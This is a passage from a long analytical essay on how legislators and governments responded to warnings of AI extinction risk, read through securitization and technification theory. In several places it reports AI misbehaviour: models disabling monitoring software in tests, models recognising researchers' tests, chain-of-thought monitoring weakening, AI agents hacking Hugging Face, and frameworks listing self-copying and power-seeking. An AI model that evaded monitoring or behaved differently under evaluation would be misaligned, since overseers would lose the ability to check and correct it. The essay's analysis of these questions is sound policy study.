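Only the pause and the ban would stop work that companies are now allowed to do. Luna's special session would be exceptional in procedure because it would interrupt the normal calendar. But she described its subject as "what the future of the U.S. looks like", which makes the nation the referent object and leaves open what the session would decide. Setting up a committee is routine for a legislature.

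The leading Republicans who joined in used a milder term than "extinction". Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers, spoke on television of legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* notes that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had used the same phrase in July for the bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The phrase also covers events such as a crippled power grid, so legislators can use it to respond to people who fear extinction without saying that they share that fear.

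House Republican leaders gave Solender no sign that they saw the matter as urgent. The House had four more days in session before the election, followed by a six-week recess. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a bill about data centres but nothing broader on AI. Many Democrats spoke of AI as work for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York called it one of the top priorities for the next Congress, and Greg Landsman of Ohio thought dealing with it would be far easier than fixing the national debt. Someone who believed that extinction was more than 10% likely within a decade would hardly want to wait four months. But Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and could not pass a bill on their own, so they may have spoken of 2027 because they lacked the votes rather than because they lacked conviction.

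One senior Democrat, the party's top member on a committee, rejected the claim, telling Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermined the credibility of the people who brought them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde expected the grammar of security to help a claim, but at least one experienced legislator found the speaker less credible for using it. Members of Congress have reason to discount dire predictions because they hear them all the time from lobbyists and campaigners.

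The same Democrat did not believe the warning at all but still supported a select committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" for every member's own staff to learn the subject when a panel could do it for them. Support for the committee therefore did not always mean that a member accepted the warning.

### Trump's rejection

Under American law only the President can declare a national emergency and so gain special powers, which made Donald Trump the most important member of the audience. On Thursday 10 September he told reporters at a Texas airport that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. The Indian Express reports that he was concerned the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win, and he added that it was leading China. Earlier that month his administration had pressed the other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation.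 By 14 September, according to Axios, he had also dismissed guardrails, saying that the only one AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Trump did not say that AI was harmless, but he located the danger in a rival's victory, which is the national securitization that Sears described. On that view, a rule that slows American companies adds to the danger. In his remark about guardrails, Trump also claimed that his own judgment could replace rules. Leaders usually make that claim after persuading an audience of a threat, but he made it while denying the threat.

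### Sanders's speech of 2 December 2026

Sanders went further than any other official in the table. In the floor speech in which he declared AI a national emergency, he openly relied on the researchers. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he said, according to the text in NDTV Profit.

He began with jobs, privacy, children's emotional health and democracy, then said the future of the human race was a greater concern than all of these. Blumenthal's remarks in July 2023 did not include such a ranking. The ranking also meets Stritzel's test of priority. Most voters who expect extinction do not rank their own concerns this way.

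Sanders then quoted 11 sources, counting the July staff letter as one. Four of them spoke of human extinction or of AI killing everyone: Geoffrey Hinton, Hubinger, Marks and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. The passages he quoted from four others, Amodei, Elon Musk, Alexandr Wang and the staff letter, were only about losing control of AI or being unable to control it. The remaining three were Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and Paul Christiano. Christiano's estimate of "something like a coin flip" was for an AI takeover, and only if progress stays on the fastest path. Sanders presented them all as warnings that AI "could potentially wipe out all of humanity". Loss of control could lead to extinction, but several of the people he quoted did not say so in the passages he used.

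He described Anthropic's delay in a similar way. He told the Senate that the company was postponing its next model because it feared the model would escape human control. Anthropic's stated reasons also included protecting the model's weights from theft.

He based his case for acting on two comparisons, saying that the government would investigate a toy maker whose product injured children and that the state would close a restaurant that made its customers ill. Both are everyday enforcement of consumer law, an odd thing to appeal to in a speech about an emergency. The comparisons are effective because they make a ban on superintelligence sound routine. They are weaker as an argument, since inspectors close restaurants after people fall ill, whereas a ban would address a harm that has not yet happened.

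Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced and said he "would rather be safe than sorry". People who declare emergencies seldom admit so much doubt. His precautionary reasoning belongs with risk grammar, but the pause and ban he wanted are the kind of measures that threat grammar justifies. Of the officials discussed here, he comes closest to accepting the researchers' whole claim, though he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

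Sanders could not use formal power on his own. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that he planned to reintroduce his legislation when the new Congress met in January.

### Von der Leyen, Sunak and the Bletchley Declaration

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament in her annual address on 13 September 2023. Kayser-Bril treats this as a turning point, because the Commission's 2021 documents on AI had listed present harms and never mentioned the collapse of society.

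She attributed the sentence to hundreds of developers, academics and experts, and did not say that she shared their fear. She did add urgency of her own, saying that the window for guiding the technology responsibly was narrowing. Her proposals were the EU's AI Act, an international panel of scientists modelled on the one for climate change, and opening Europe's supercomputers to AI start-ups. Opening the supercomputers would speed up AI development, if only in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the technology might kill everyone.

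Rishi Sunak, then British Prime Minister, quoted the same statement but tried to calm fears about the risk. In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the world's first summit on AI safety, he described the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI completely and read out the statement. He then said that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over it, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He argued that governments should study the risk because the consequences would be so serious if it were real.

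Stritzel's three marks of a security claim are survival, priority and urgency. Sunak accepted that human survival might be at stake, and he gave the subject some priority by organizing a summit and setting up a public institute to test models. He quoted the extinction warning, but he explicitly denied urgency and used the occasion to reassure people.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. They recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned problems of control. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The signatories promised to share research, develop risk-based policies, and meet again, and they noted that countries'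 approaches might differ.

The softer language of the Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence that governments privately doubted the claim. Washington, Beijing and Brussels all had to approve the text, so it could go no further than the least alarmed of them would accept. Each delegation represented its own government rather than humanity as a whole, and each could have wording removed.

Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, challenged the use of the word "existential" in a speech in London on the first day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. She accepted that AI-made biological weapons or AI-enabled cyberattacks could endanger the existence of humanity, but asked whether losing his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm was not also existential for an old man. Securitization theorists would accept her usage. She moved the referent object from the species to the individual and made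 the case for regulating the systems already in use.

Three years later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham sounded more worried than Sunak had but said less about extinction. Sanders quoted him as saying that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 "than in the previous six months combined", and that the prospect of AI tools developing without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". AI that improves itself without people is an important step in the argument for extinction risk, but Burnham did not make the rest of that argument, at least in the passage Sanders quoted.

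### The UN Security Council and China

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than most national leaders in 2023. In June, he said that the loudest warnings about AI came from its designers, some of whom had compared the danger to nuclear war, and that the world must take those warnings seriously. He favoured an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

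On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first meeting on AI, chaired by Britain. Secretary-General Guterres again reported the developers' fear of existential risks. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments could not leave the development of powerful AI to companies.

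Members of the Security Council responded differently to the subject of AI. Russia's representative doubted that the council should discuss it at all and wanted experts to do so elsewhere. This objection matters because treating AI as a topic for specialists denies that it is a security issue, and the council's binding powers depend on its finding a threat to international peace.

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei, the chief executives of two rival companies, briefed the council in person, according to the Associated Press. Three years earlier, a company had sent a co-founder. The speakers now had higher standing, but the council's rules had not changed, and a briefing commits no member to anything. Two weeks before the briefing, the President of one country with a veto had said he was not worried.

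When Chinese officials discuss the danger, their standard phrase is that AI must always remain under human control. Xi Jinping's government included it in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and Xi repeated it in Washington in September 2026. At the Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador also said that people should be able to press a pause button at critical moments.

The phrase "human control" appears in ethical guidelines that a Chinese government committee issued in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so the 2023 warnings signed by Hinton and others cannot have inspired it. It can mean preventing machines from overpowering humanity, or preventing them from doing anything the authorities have not approved. Guo and Zhang's finding that Chinese policy texts associate safety with stability suggests that the second meaning is usually at least implied.

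China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, comes much closer to the researchers' fears. It lists among future risks that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The framework places these among many other risks for developers and regulators to manage, and describes them in the language of product safety.

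Governments from Britain to China thus tended to replace "extinction" with "catastrophe", "control" or "security", which fitted their existing institutions. This made agreement easier but also removed the part of the claim that might have justified breaking rules.

### Why the reaction was stronger in 2026

The response in Congress in September 2026 was larger than in 2023. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* described it as broader than the reaction to earlier statements by AI company staff, with lawmakers who seldom join these debates taking part. Possible explanations include what the speakers said, the hacking incidents that summer, and the approaching election.

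The timing favours the explanation that the speakers' words prompted the response. Members responded within days of Coxon's post, and several mentioned it, whereas the staff letter of 28 July had drawn no comparable response. Coxon was a single, little-known researcher, but he used plainer language ("it could kill us all"), he had given up shares to say it, and colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

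The wording cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the May 2023 statement also used the word "extinction". Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei, who had far more standing than Coxon. If a stark warning from credible people were enough, dozens of legislators should have called for urgent action then.

Legislators who took the warnings seriously in 2023 had to rely on arguments about future systems. By 2026 they could cite cases in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, and The Straits Times reports that several such cases had prompted calls for tighter rules. In the same month, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, and Thune spoke of catastrophic risks. Both happened before Coxon was publicly known.

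The incidents explain the content of the response better than its timing. By the second week of September the Hugging Face attack was two months old, and it had not caused a rush of statements on the same scale when it became public. But many of the proposals members made after Coxon's post, such as audits, testing and kill switches, apply at least as well to an AI agent breaking into a computer as to human extinction. Burnham's remarks also fit the incidents, since he was not facing an American election and Sanders quoted him talking about cyberattacks.

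The election came eight weeks after the post. Democrats could blame Republicans for years of inaction, and Morelle did, saying they "should be ashamed". Members could demand urgent action knowing that the House would soon adjourn and nobody would have to vote on a pause. The election also explains the split between the parties, since the party in power had to defend its record.

But Luna, Cruz and Moran were Republicans and gained nothing by making their own leaders look slow. Sanders had won a new six-year term in 2024, and he gave his speech a month after the midterms. He did cite the results, telling the Senate that voters in 46 out of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit new data centres, which he called "an unmistakable message". However, those votes concerned data centres rather than human survival.

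It also became easier for members to speak up. On 9 September OpenAI called for compulsory national safety requirements, and California enacted a law on independent AI auditors, which the company supported. "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated," Landsman told Solender. Legislators run little risk in demanding regulation that the industry has already asked for, whatever they believe about human survival.

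In the most plausible account, each factor played a different role. The incidents made lawmakers readier to believe that AI systems could act against their makers' wishes. Coxon's resignation gave them an occasion to speak and a human story, which a two-month-old hacking case had not. The election and the parties' positions in Congress determined who spoke most forcefully and helped to ensure that little beyond talk happened before November. This account rests on the order of events and on reporters' accounts of a single week, and nobody has systematically interviewed the members about their reasons. The Thune and House proposals came before Coxon's post, which is fairly strong evidence that the post did not create congressional interest in catastrophic AI risk. The order of events is much weaker evidence about how many members came to believe in September that AI might kill everyone, and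 few of them stated that belief as their own.

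## How technical expertise shaped what policymakers took up

In September 2026, members of Congress proposed audits, tests and kill switches. Sam Altman had recommended independent audits and safety tests to senators in May 2023, and Stuart Russell had recommended a kill switch two months later. Many of the lawmakers never said that AI might kill everyone, but they proposed remedies suggested by people who had said so. Technification may help explain this.

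### How technification shields a claim

Hansen and Nissenbaum, in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), developed the concept to explain how computer security became a matter of national security. They treat technification as a speech act, like a securitizing move. The speaker presents an issue as one that only expert knowledge can resolve, and therefore as "politically neutral or unquestionably normatively desirable". Their reasoning on why this protects a security claim from political challenge runs roughly as follows:

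1. The feared event has never happened, so people cannot judge the claim from experience. They turn to experts, who gain "the authority to speak about the unknown".
2. Outsiders, including most politicians, cannot check what the experts tell them. The subject is difficult and changes quickly, and companies and armies keep part of it secret.
3. If the danger is grave, leaving it to amateurs seems irresponsible, so the security claim strengthens the experts' position.
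4. The experts appear to serve a neutral goal, so they can declare a threat without looking like politicians. Anyone who objects seems to be arguing with engineering.

An engineer who recommends a standard gives opponents nothing to attack, unlike a minister who asks for emergency powers. Hansen and Nissenbaum illustrate this with Estonia. In 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, and attackers then flooded the websites of the parliament, the president and the two largest banks. Officials spoke of terrorism, and computer experts explained the attacks to the press. The government hardly mentioned the grievances of the Russian-speaking minority, which had started the dispute, and the remaining task was to design better defences.

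AI extinction risk fits the first three steps well. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison supports deferring to experts, because a legislature that slow cannot keep up with the technology.

The fourth step fits AI less well. Hansen and Nissenbaum contrast computer scientists with environmental scientists, whose repeated public disputes have led people to see some of them as political actors. AI researchers have signed rival letters and argued in public since 2023, so they may now be closer to environmental scientists.

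Hansen and Nissenbaum also distinguish technification from desecuritization. Both can end talk of an emergency, but technification closes off the ordinary political argument that desecuritization allows.

### Expert advice and epistemic communities

Ordinary expert advice leaves the value judgement to the politician. A virologist can tell a minister how quickly a virus spreads in classrooms, but whether to close the schools also depends on how much lessons matter, which is not a scientific question. If the virologist says that the science requires closure, she technifies the decision by presenting a value judgement as a scientific conclusion.

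Unlike technification, which is a way of presenting an issue, an epistemic community is a group of people. The political scientist Peter Haas defined it in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas argued that governments turn to such networks when uncertain about an issue, and used the idea to explain international cooperation against pollution in the Mediterranean and against chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

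The scientists who draft the IDAIS statements come close to this definition, but AI researchers as a whole do not, because they disagree about causes and about what would count as evidence. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, for example, know the same arguments but disagree about whether ordinary engineering can keep powerful systems safe.

An epistemic community can exist without technification, since its members may campaign openly for a treaty. A single company scientist can also technify an issue without the backing of such a community.

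### From extinction to a list of capabilities

Nobody can test a model for extinction, so people who wanted officials to act had to name something testable. A few days before the one-sentence statement of May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They listed dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and self-copying. As a guide to what "extreme" meant, they suggested hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or tens of thousands of deaths, roughly 1/100,000 of the number extinction would cause.

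President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a shorter list. It covered models that could pose a serious risk to security, and gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

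The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names almost the same dangers and adds harmful manipulation.

A list of dangers lets officials act on one of them without first deciding whether humanity might die out. Health departments already have people who understand pathogens, and officials who think extinction is science fiction can still worry about terrorists using chatbots.

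A list of dangerous capabilities loses the connection to extinction. Weapons and cyberattacks concern people misusing AI, so only evading human control matches what Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger mainly fear. The list omits the slow accumulation of disruptions that Kasirzadeh described because no single capability produces it. It also describes one model at a time, while about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

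### From capabilities to tests

Testers then have to turn each capability into a task. To test whether a model helps people make weapons, they can compare how far beginners get with and without it. To test whether a model evades control, they can place it in a simulated company and record whether it switches off the monitoring software.

Tests give sceptics evidence beyond opinion, which the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's discussions had wanted. Other researchers can also repeat a test and dispute its method.

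A clean test result can still mislead. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring once in every 1,000 runs. A tester who runs it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts, yet a million uses would produce about 1,000. The tester would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% sure that the rate was below one in 1,000.

Even that calculation depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Jacob Coxon said that models now recognize researchers' tests, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects them to get better at it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) also quotes Pachocki admitting, of future capabilities, that "we may not be testing for them today". Many people who fear extinction worry most about a danger that nobody has thought of yet, which tests would not cover.

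### From tests to thresholds and reports

Regulators also need to decide which developers must test and report. Most have started from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins and compare it with a fixed threshold, and would find it hard to hide a very large run. A high threshold also spares small companies these requirements.

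Under Biden's order, a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can argue that the model is an exception.

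Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and Grok-3, released in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate | US order: above 10^26 | EU AI Act: above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Below (one-fifth of the threshold) | Above (twice the threshold) |
| Grok-3 | About 4.6 × 10^26 | Above (4.6 times the threshold) | Above (46 times the threshold) |

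Both models exceed the EU threshold, but only Grok-3 exceeds the American one. However, President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, about four weeks before xAI released Grok-3. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither number measures danger. Grok-3 took about 23 times as many operations as GPT-4, but nobody could conclude that it was 23 times as dangerous, or even that it was more dangerous. Operations measure what went into a model, and the connection to harm is loose for several reasons:

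- Researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a model as capable as one right at the American threshold would by then fit under the European one.
- Developers can make a finished model much more capable by giving it tools or training it to reason at length, often for a small fraction of the original compute.
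- A specialized model can be dangerous at a far smaller size. Biden's officials recognized this and set a limit of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
- A developer could spend 10^26 operations on forecasting the weather.

The tenfold gap between the two thresholds also suggests that neither came from a measurement of danger, since officials in Washington and Brussels had much the same science. No publicly known model exceeded 10^26 when Biden signed his order, so that threshold applied only to future models, while GPT-4 already exceeded the EU's. Each choice was partly about how many companies to burden, a political question that is easy to overlook when the answer is a technical number.

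The estimates are uncertain too. Neither company has published its model's training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from what is known about the hardware and the length of training. If its estimate for GPT-4 is a little more than twice the true figure, GPT-4 falls below the European threshold.

By this stage, policymakers had responded to warnings about human extinction by requiring companies to file reports on their models. The requirement did not itself let officials stop anyone from training a model.

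The rule's technical form did not protect it from politics either. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and Trump did so on his first day back in office, without needing to show that the 10^26 threshold was wrong.

### The Insight Forums and the closed briefings

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, all closed to the press and the public. More than 60 senators attended the first, along with more than 20 guests. The guests included Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Jensen Huang and the heads of Google and Microsoft, as well as union leaders, a civil rights leader and the computer scientist Deborah Raji. Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. Josh Hawley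 stayed away and likened the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

Schumer named the eighth forum, held on 6 December, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The guests included Bengio, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers extinction fears far-fetched. Schumer reportedly asked the participants for their p(doom). Few officials have put the extinction claim to experts so directly, but a senator with no training in the field can do little with these estimates except compare them with one another.

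In May 2024, five months after the discussion of doomsday, Schumer and three other senators published a policy roadmap based on the forums. The relevant heading was "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" and no longer mentioned doomsday. The senators recommended a "capabilities-focused risk-based approach", with standard methods for testing and evaluation. They also proposed a much more expensive programme to advance the technology, asking for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence.

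The change does not prove that experts persuaded the senators to drop the subject, because four senators from two parties had to agree on every line, and a bland heading makes that easier. Schumer's office published written statements from participants, but no transcript exists of the replies.

The transcript of the public hearing in May 2023 shows that Senator Blumenthal took a warning about extinction to be about jobs, and that Gary Marcus objected. A similar misunderstanding in a closed meeting would have left no public record. Closed meetings suit technification because the people who might challenge an expert's framing are not there.

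Closed briefings continued in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Huang, privately briefed two House committees on 1 December, shortly before he was due to appear in public before the Senate Banking Committee. The House members heard from someone with unusual knowledge of the industry and a large stake in its growth, with no opposing expert's reply on the public record.

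Legislators have a fair reason to meet in private. Companies will not discuss security weaknesses or unreleased models in public, and describing a dangerous capability in detail may help someone use it. These concerns justify discussing particular facts in private, but not the question of how much risk the country should accept.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to putting outsiders inside the company, one remedy for company secrecy. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and in November Amodei proposed making the practice compulsory. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would run the compulsory tests under his plan. Authorities could block a model if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

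An embedded evaluator can examine a model months before the public hears of it and ask the people who trained it why it behaves as it does. This access addresses Hansen and Nissenbaum's point that outsiders cannot check what experts tell them.

But outside evaluation only slightly increases the number of people who can check a company's claims. METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote a report on Anthropic, and the public version is redacted. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspects that the full version contains measurements of Anthropic's models that the company has not released. Calvin has no inside information and may be wrong. Even so, legislators who read the public version cannot examine the evidence themselves and must rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement,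 because METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer.

In his reply to Amodei's November essay, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify the risk reports that evaluators and auditors check in a way that a determined company could not game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and kept a separate policy. He fears that companies will write one document for the regulator and follow another. Banks can also try to mislead their supervisors, but those supervisors have long-established measures, such as capital as a share of assets, while AI evaluators have no equivalent measure of control over a model.

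Amodei's proposals persuaded few people outside Anthropic, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cold reception. Some critics wanted much stricter rules. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar's reply that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

### Pachocki's perplexity limits

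On 22 November, eight days before Amodei's second essay, Jakub Pachocki proposed a different way to decide when developers should stop. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from one simple process, training a model to predict data. If new abilities appear as prediction improves, developers could use the quality of prediction as a common measure of progress and agree on limits expressed in it.

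Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. The model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower scores mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, e^(−score) gives a typical probability for the correct token. The scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and mathematics below come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and the lowest range comes from Pachocki's forecast.

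| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4: reliable step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| About 0.68–0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he cannot name | 50–51% |

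Pachocki wants developers to commit to not crossing a limit until they reach a specified safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or programs read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects this method to become less reliable. He also thinks AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these could outpace progress in monitoring.

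Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because the score falls when a better training method improves a model, even if training uses no extra operations. A compute limit would not capture that improvement. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, supported using perplexity and published a score of 0.819 for one of his company's models.

Perplexity does not measure danger. In the table, GPT-4 scores 40% and models that solve open problems in mathematics score 47%, but nobody could have predicted that difference in ability from the percentages alone. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. He adds that OpenAI's models improve in many ways at once, so a better score and better mathematics may arrive together without one causing the other.

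Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure, and Mint's *Explained* lists them. Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it leaves out what developers add after the first stage of training, above all reasoning. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have let OpenAI develop its reasoning models unhindered.

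The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Part of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would not reach 0. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability. If he is right, equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger increases in capability.

On the day the essay appeared, Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their models score 1.00 and 0.75. The second model would seem to have passed the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems, even though it predicts no better than the first. Suleyman suggested dividing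 by the number of bytes of text instead, since this does not depend on how a company splits words.

Someone must choose the text for a perplexity test and keep it secret, because a model trained on the text will predict it far too well. OpenAI used a snapshot of its own code, which Microsoft could use only with OpenAI's permission. According to IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that Pachocki, the chief scientist, did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. He also set no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

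Pachocki's proposal resembles technification, since it turns the question of when to stop into a score that few people can interpret. But OpenAI also opened the subject to argument by publishing figures it had kept private, which helped competitors and gave critics something to examine. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, suspected that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI took its measurements. Specialists outside the company could now join the argument, although legislators would have struggled to take part.

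### Who defines the danger and the remedy

Critics can object that this framing lets companies define both the danger and the remedy. In Pachocki's version, a developer chooses the measure, controls the test, and sets better monitoring as the condition for continuing development. His company already runs a research programme on monitoring. If the danger is that models outgrow the tools for monitoring them, the natural response is to build better tools and continue development.

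The discussion then leaves out whether anyone should build such systems at all, because no score can answer that question. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Such a limit assumes that somebody will build superintelligence. The objection holds without the self-interest argument, since sincere engineers would also tend to describe the danger in terms of what they know how to measure.

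Legislators cannot write a vague fear into law. A company has to know what the law forbids before it acts, an inspector has to know what to look for, and a judge has to be able to tell whether anyone broke the rule. "Do not build anything that might end humanity" meets none of these requirements. Casar's ban has the same problem, because whoever decides which systems are "too powerful for humans to control" will need tests much like those the companies use.

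The Biological Weapons Convention shows that governments can prohibit something without a technical measure of its danger. It bars states from holding biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, a rule based on purpose rather than a numerical threshold. But the treaty has no inspections, and the secret Soviet programme exposed this weakness. States need measurements to check whether others are complying.

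The reply therefore justifies measuring, but not letting companies choose what to measure and where to set the limit. Engineers design the equipment that records a car's speed, but a town council decides whether the limit should be 20 or 30 miles an hour, because that choice trades pedestrians' lives against drivers' time. Whether developers should stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 or 0.68 is the same kind of choice. The objection is strong against limits that developers agree among themselves, as Pachocki proposes. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, because public agencies could run the tests and stop a model, though officials would still depend heavily on companies to tell them what to test.

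### How much technification explains

Technification, the treatment of an issue as a matter for technical experts, explains the content of the policies fairly well. The dangers named in Biden's order and the EU's code closely follow lists that AI researchers drew up, and discussion at Schumer's forums moved from doomsday scenarios to test methods. Lawmakers with no technical background are unlikely to have arrived on their own at 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold for training compute.

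Technification explains much less about why lawmakers wanted to act at all. In 2023, senators kept citing their failure to regulate social media as a reason to act. In 2026, Coxon's plain warning moved Congress far more than the careful technical request in the July staff letter, which suggests that technical presentation was not the main reason for uptake. Technification also depends on listeners seeing the experts as neutral, and most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

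Another explanation is that officials took up whatever their existing departments could handle. Loss of control helps distinguish the two explanations because researchers describe it in terms as technical as those they use for biological weapons, but no department already covers it. If technical language were enough, governments should have taken up both dangers equally. The Bletchley Declaration emphasised cybersecurity and biotechnology over control, which suggests that existing departments mattered more. Biden's order is evidence against this, since it named evasion of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

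Whether a technical proposal survived also depended on how politically difficult it was to adopt. Altman, Lindsey Graham and Gary Marcus all supported licensing at the May 2023 hearing. Biden's officials instead adopted reporting requirements, which put little burden on companies, and Congress never created a licensing agency. By 2025 Altman had turned against requiring approval before release.

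## Emergency measures: what followed, and the case for and against them

By early December 2026, no government had set aside its normal rules on the grounds that AI might cause human extinction. Members of Congress had drafted bills, three American states had passed laws, the White House had signed an accord with six companies, and two frontier developers had interrupted their own work. The US government had made one company switch off two models within hours, but it gave a reason other than extinction risk.

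### What would count as extraordinary

Testing and reporting duties are not extraordinary in themselves, since drug makers and airlines already have them, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells pointed out. Even an order to stop can be routine. A company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. In March 2019, aviation authorities around the world used powers they had held for decades to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people.

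An AI measure would go further than this, and meet the strict test in the 1998 book, if officials acted without the reasons, hearings or votes that normally come first. Balzacq's looser test requires only a new policy tailored to the threat, such as a law that stops a whole industry before anyone has found a fault in a particular system. The table marks such cases "partly".

| Response in 2026 | Who acted | Binding? | Set aside normal rules? | Was extinction the stated reason? | Status in early December 2026 |
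|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | US government | Yes | Partly: same-day order without detailed reasons, under existing powers | No, national security | Anthropic has since released newer versions |
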